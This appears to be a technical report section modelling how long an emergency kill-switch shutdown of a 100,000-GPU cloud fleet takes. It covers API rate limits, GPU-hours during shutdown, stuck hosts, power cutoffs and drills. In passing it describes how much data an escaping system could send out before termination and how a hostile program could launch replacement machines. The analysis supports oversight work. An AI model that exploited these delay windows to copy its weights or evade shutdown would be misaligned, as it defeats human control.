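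## A timeline for 100,000 accelerators

A developer with 100,000 GPUs in one AWS account and region needs about ten minutes to terminate them all under the default limits, if nothing goes wrong. Almost all of that time passes before AWS accepts the last request. Terminating the same fleet takes less than two minutes if it is already split among five accounts. Termination can take hours if a few hosts get stuck or the control plane fails.

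### Combining the stages

The stages overlap, so the total time is less than the sum of their drain times. AWS starts shutting down the first machines while the shutdown tool waits to send requests for the rest. Suppose the API needs 575 seconds to accept requests for the whole fleet and the control plane could process them in 250. The control plane keeps up as the requests arrive, so the total is about 575 seconds instead of 825.

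Delays that don't depend on the fleet's size, such as the time an operating system takes to shut down, do add to the total, because the last machine goes through them too. This gives a simple estimate:

time until the last machine is idle ≈ longest drain time + sum of the fixed delays

The estimate is too low if one stage has to finish before another can begin. For example, a tool might wait for every managed group to reach zero before terminating any other machines. The estimate can also be too low for Google Cloud, where slow shutdowns can delay later requests and so lengthen the drain time.

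### Acceptance times at the three providers

The table shows how long each provider takes to accept the last request for a fleet in one account and region. It assumes default limits and full buckets.

| Method | 12,500 instances with eight GPUs | 25,000 instances with four GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| AWS, ten instances per call | 9 min 35 s | 20 min |
| AWS, one instance per call | 41 min 20 s | 83 min |
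| Azure, individual deletions | 22 min | 47 min |
| Google Cloud, 500 operations in flight, 60 seconds each | 24 min | 49 min |

Halving the number of GPUs per instance more than doubles the time, because the initial burst stays the same size. Terminating a fleet of 100,000 Trainium2 chips in batches at AWS, with sixteen chips per instance, would take only 4 minutes and 23 seconds.

The AWS and Azure times follow from limits that AWS and Microsoft publish. On Azure, extra identities save little time for a fleet of this size, because Azure Resource Manager accepts 12,500 deletions from one identity in 20.5 minutes and Microsoft Compute needs 22 minutes for them. Extra identities matter more for smaller fleets.

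The Google Cloud row is only an illustration. Google Cloud doesn't list its quota for deletions, so the row uses the general default of 500 and assumes each operation takes 60 seconds. With eight-GPU machines, the total would be 25 minutes. It would rise to 50 minutes if each operation took two minutes, or fall to 13 if the deletion quota were 1,000 and operations still took 60 seconds. The separate per-minute quota would lengthen the 25-minute total only if it allowed fewer than 500 deletions a minute.

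### A full timeline at AWS

The rest of the calculation uses AWS, because its published limits cover both calls and instances. The other inputs are illustrative.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet | 12,500 instances with eight GPUs, in one account and region | Example |
| Resource limit | 1,000 instances at once, then 20 a second | Published |
| Request limit | 100 calls at once, then 5 a second | Published |
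| Batch size | Ten instances per call | Operator's choice |
| Blocking launches and listing the fleet | 10 seconds | Illustrative |
| Getting each order to its host | 5 seconds | Illustrative |
| Ending the job on each machine | 15 seconds | Illustrative |

In this example, the control plane keeps up with the API, no machine has termination protection, every instance ID is valid, and nothing launches replacements. The 15 seconds allowed for a GPU machine is longer than the 3 to 8 seconds Mao and Humphrey measured for small AWS machines.

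The fixed delays total 30 seconds, so the last GPU is idle 605 seconds after the order:

| Time since the order | Instances accepted | Instances idle | GPUs still running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 1,000 | 0 | 100,000 |
| 30 seconds | 1,400 | 1,000 | 92,000 |
| 1 minute | 2,000 | 1,600 | 87,200 |
| 2 minutes | 3,200 | 2,800 | 77,600 |
| 5 minutes | 6,800 | 6,400 | 48,800 |
| 10 minutes | 12,500 | 12,400 | 800 |
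| 10 minutes 5 seconds | 12,500 | 12,500 | 0 |

Machines in the first burst are idle after 30 seconds, but a machine at the end of the queue keeps running for ten minutes. In that time, it could send out about 750 gigabytes of weights at ten gigabits a second.

### Work done during the shutdown

The finishing time doesn't show how much computing the fleet does before it stops. AWS accepts the first 1,000 terminations at once, and the other 11,500 instances then fall to zero at a steady rate over 575 seconds. On average, each of these runs for half that time, so together they do about 7,350 GPU-hours of work. For *N* instances with *g* GPUs each, a burst of *B* and a refill rate of *r* per second, the general formula is:

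GPU-hours while waiting for acceptance = *g* × (*N* − *B*)²/(7,200 × *r*)

The work grows roughly with the square of the number of instances, so doubling the number of eight-GPU instances from 12,500 to 25,000 raises it from 7,350 GPU-hours to 32,000. Splitting a fleet among accounts reduces the work.

Each second of fixed delay adds about 28 GPU-hours, since it applies to all 100,000 GPUs. The 30 seconds in the example add 833, for a total of about 8,200 GPU-hours, as much work as the whole fleet does in about five minutes at full speed. By comparison, the 35-second limit that OpenAI gives for its Control Room would allow at most 970 GPU-hours on a fleet this large.

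Much of this computing may be useless to the job. In this example, the first machines go idle 30 seconds after the order, and a synchronous training run stalls within about 20 seconds of losing them. The run can therefore do at most about 1,400 GPU-hours of useful training in that time. An inference service with one copy of the model on each machine can use all 8,200 GPU-hours.

### Changing one assumption at a time

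Each row below changes only one part of the AWS example. The GPU-hours cover the time from the order until the last GPU is idle.

| Change | Last GPU idle | GPU-hours | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 min 5 s | 8,200 | Resource limit |
| One instance per call | 41 min 50 s | 35,000 | Request limit |
| Four GPUs per instance | 20 min 30 s | 16,800 | Resource limit |
| Half terminated, half stopped | 4 min 53 s | 3,900 | Resource limits for both actions |
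| All limits tripled | 3 min 8 s | 2,500 | Resource limit |
| Five equal accounts | 1 min 45 s | 1,500 | Resource limit in each account |
| Group-level deletion | At least 30 s | At least 830 | Unpublished internal rate |
| Every machine takes five minutes to shut down | 14 min 50 s | 16,100 | Resource limit, then grace period |
| 1 percent of machines stuck for three hours | 3 h 10 min | 11,200 | Faulty hosts |
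| Control plane slows to 10 terminations a second | 21 min 20 s | 18,200 | Control plane |
| Control plane stalls for 5 h 40 min | At least 5 h 40 min | At least 567,000 | Control plane |

#### Faster requests

Larger batches give the biggest improvement for the least effort, because the developer only has to change the tool. Stopping half the fleet while terminating the other half also needs no approval from AWS, and it roughly halves the time if the two actions have separate buckets.

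Tripling the limits works only if the developer accounts for both the resource limit and the request limit. If AWS triples only the resource limit and the tool still sends ten instances per call, acceptance takes 230 seconds because of the request limit. Sending 30 instances per call reduces that to 158 seconds, the same as tripling both limits.

Five accounts would be faster still, because they have five times the burst and five times the refill rate. With 13 accounts, the whole fleet would fit inside the bursts, and the API would no longer cause any delay. The control plane would then probably be the bottleneck. At the hypothetical rate of 200 terminations a second used earlier, terminating the fleet would take about 63 seconds, plus the fixed delays.

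A fleet spread over several regions gets some of this benefit automatically. One account with 6,250 instances in each of two regions would finish terminating them all in less than five minutes.

#### Deleting whole groups

The estimate for group-level deletion is the least certain in the table. On Azure, 12,500 machines with custom images fit into 21 scale sets, and the API could accept all 21 deletions within seconds. But if Azure also applies its rate limit for individual deletions to the machines inside the scale sets, deleting them could still take 22 minutes.

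Deleting 100,000 accelerators on Google Cloud takes 13 group requests. Google Cloud marks these requests DONE before the machines are gone, so a developer who plans to rely on group deletion has to measure how long it takes.

#### Slow and stuck machines

A five-minute grace period delays the last machine by the same amount whether every machine uses all of it or only a few do, provided that one of the slow machines is near the end of the queue. But the fleet does an extra 7,900 GPU-hours of work if all 12,500 machines take five minutes to shut down, compared with an extra 8 if only 13 do.

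Stuck machines have a similar effect. The table assumes that 125 instances, with 1,000 GPUs between them, keep computing for three hours before AWS forces them off. This raises the GPU-hours by just over a third but makes the shutdown almost 19 times as long. In practice, most stuck machines may already have ended their jobs.

Replacement launches have a smaller effect at AWS. A hostile program that launched new machines as fast as the default limits allow would add about two minutes.

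#### An impaired control plane

In this example, the control plane becomes the bottleneck instead of the API if it processes fewer than about 22 terminations a second. Below that rate, raising the API limits or adding accounts doesn't help.

The last row uses the time AWS needed to restore all its host leases in October 2025. It assumes that the order arrives just as the fault begins and that no termination succeeds, which is probably worse than what customers experienced. In that case, a fleet of 100,000 GPUs would do about 70 times as much work as in the basic example.

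The government can't count on cutting electricity as a quick alternative. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a report from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, finds that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could swiftly and lawfully cut power to stop an escaped AI. In two recent events, on-site backup power also kept data centers running after they lost their grid connection. The report calls cutting grid power a weak backstop at best and expects that, if companies don't act voluntarily, the government would realistically have to go through the courts. A provider that controls the building can switch off its own servers without a court order, so a developer should agree on a procedure with the provider in advance.

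Human delay can also add more time than all the API steps combined. If 100,000 accelerators ran for another 2.5 hours, as long as OpenAI took to stop one training run in September 2026, they would do 250,000 GPU-hours of work.

### What a drill should measure

Most of the fixed delays are unpublished, so a developer needs a drill to replace the illustrative values with measured ones. Governments are starting to take an interest in such tests. Stan reports that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued an executive order on September 18, 2026, calling for a frontier-model kill switch and regular state checks of whether it works. *AI Kill Switches*, a guide for policymakers by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, lists verification among the questions to settle when issuing a shutdown order, along with which intervention would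 be least disruptive, who controls it and how to reach them.

The developer should record when 50, 95, 99 and 100 percent of the fleet's accelerators are idle. A single finishing time can't distinguish a fleet that shut down slowly throughout from one that stopped quickly except for a few machines. In the AWS example, the results would be:

| Case | 50 percent | 95 percent | 99 percent | 100 percent |
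|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 4 min 53 s | 9 min 34 s | 9 min 59 s | 10 min 5 s |
| Five equal accounts | 43 s | 1 min 39 s | 1 min 44 s | 1 min 45 s |
| Five-minute shutdown on every machine | 9 min 38 s | 14 min 19 s | 14 min 44 s | 14 min 50 s |
| 1 percent stuck for three hours | 4 min 56 s | 9 min 40 s | 10 min 5 s | 3 h 10 min |

Under a rate limit, the number of running machines falls steadily, so the last 5 percent take only about half a minute. A long gap between 99 and 100 percent points to stuck machines. If all four times are later by the same amount, the cause is a fixed delay, such as the grace period or the tool starting slowly.

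The tool should also record four timestamps for each instance: when it sent the request, when the API accepted it, when software on the machine last reported a running job, and when the API first listed the instance as "terminated". The gaps between these timestamps show which stage caused a delay. A count of rate-limit errors shows whether the tool was sending requests too early.

#### Drills on part of the fleet

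A drill on 1,000 AWS machines in one account can't measure the refill rate, because all the terminations fit inside the initial burst. With 3,000 machines, the last 2,000 have to wait for new tokens. If the API accepts *n*₁ terminations by time *t*₁ and *n*₂ by time *t*₂, both after the burst, the rate is:

*r* = (*n*₂ − *n*₁)/(*t*₂ − *t*₁)

The developer can then calculate the time for 12,500 instances. The number of stuck machines is harder to predict from a small drill. If one machine in 1,000 hangs, there is a 90 percent chance that none will hang in a drill with 100 machines, and about a 5 percent chance in a drill with 3,000. The drill also needs some GPU machines to show how long a real job takes to end.

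A full drill is expensive mainly because restarting takes so long. Under AWS's default limits, launching 12,500 instances takes 96 minutes. The shutdown and restart together would cost about 82,000 GPU-hours of lost computing time, or $246,000 at a hypothetical $3 an hour. A synchronous training job would lose more, since it might have to wait for almost all the machines. A drill would cost least when a developer is about to give up a large group of machines anyway.

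The TerminateInstances call has a "dry run" option that tests whether the caller has the necessary permissions without terminating anything, according to AWS. A developer could run it every day from the shutdown tool, at almost no cost, to catch expired or missing credentials. The dry run doesn't test how quickly the control plane and the hosts respond.

The drill should begin with the alert that would start a real shutdown. Stan reports that in the September incident, OpenAI expected the training run to stop automatically, but staff had to end it by hand. A drill that began with someone typing the termination command would have missed that fault.

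#### Published tests at a similar scale

Some public tests have reached a similar scale but measured other operations. Researchers on ATLAS, a particle physics experiment at CERN, ran simulations on Google Cloud in as many as 100,000 job slots at once. Their paper, *Total cost of ownership and evaluation of Google cloud resources* (2024), reports that reaching this number took one to two hours. This is the time taken to start work, not to stop it. The test also used far fewer than 100,000 instances, because a job slot is the share of a machine that runs one job.

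Before the ATLAS test, the researchers cleared all other jobs from the site, which made the results easier to interpret. A developer running a first shutdown drill should likewise keep other programs from using the same API limits, then repeat the drill under normal conditions. The researchers also had to repeat their test with a slower start because machines had accepted jobs before their shared file system was ready. The developer should allow for the same problem when restarting the fleet.

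Google Cloud's Kubernetes test on 130,000 machines is closer to a shutdown, but it removed pods and left the machines on. It therefore did not measure how fast the control plane or the hosts can terminate instances.
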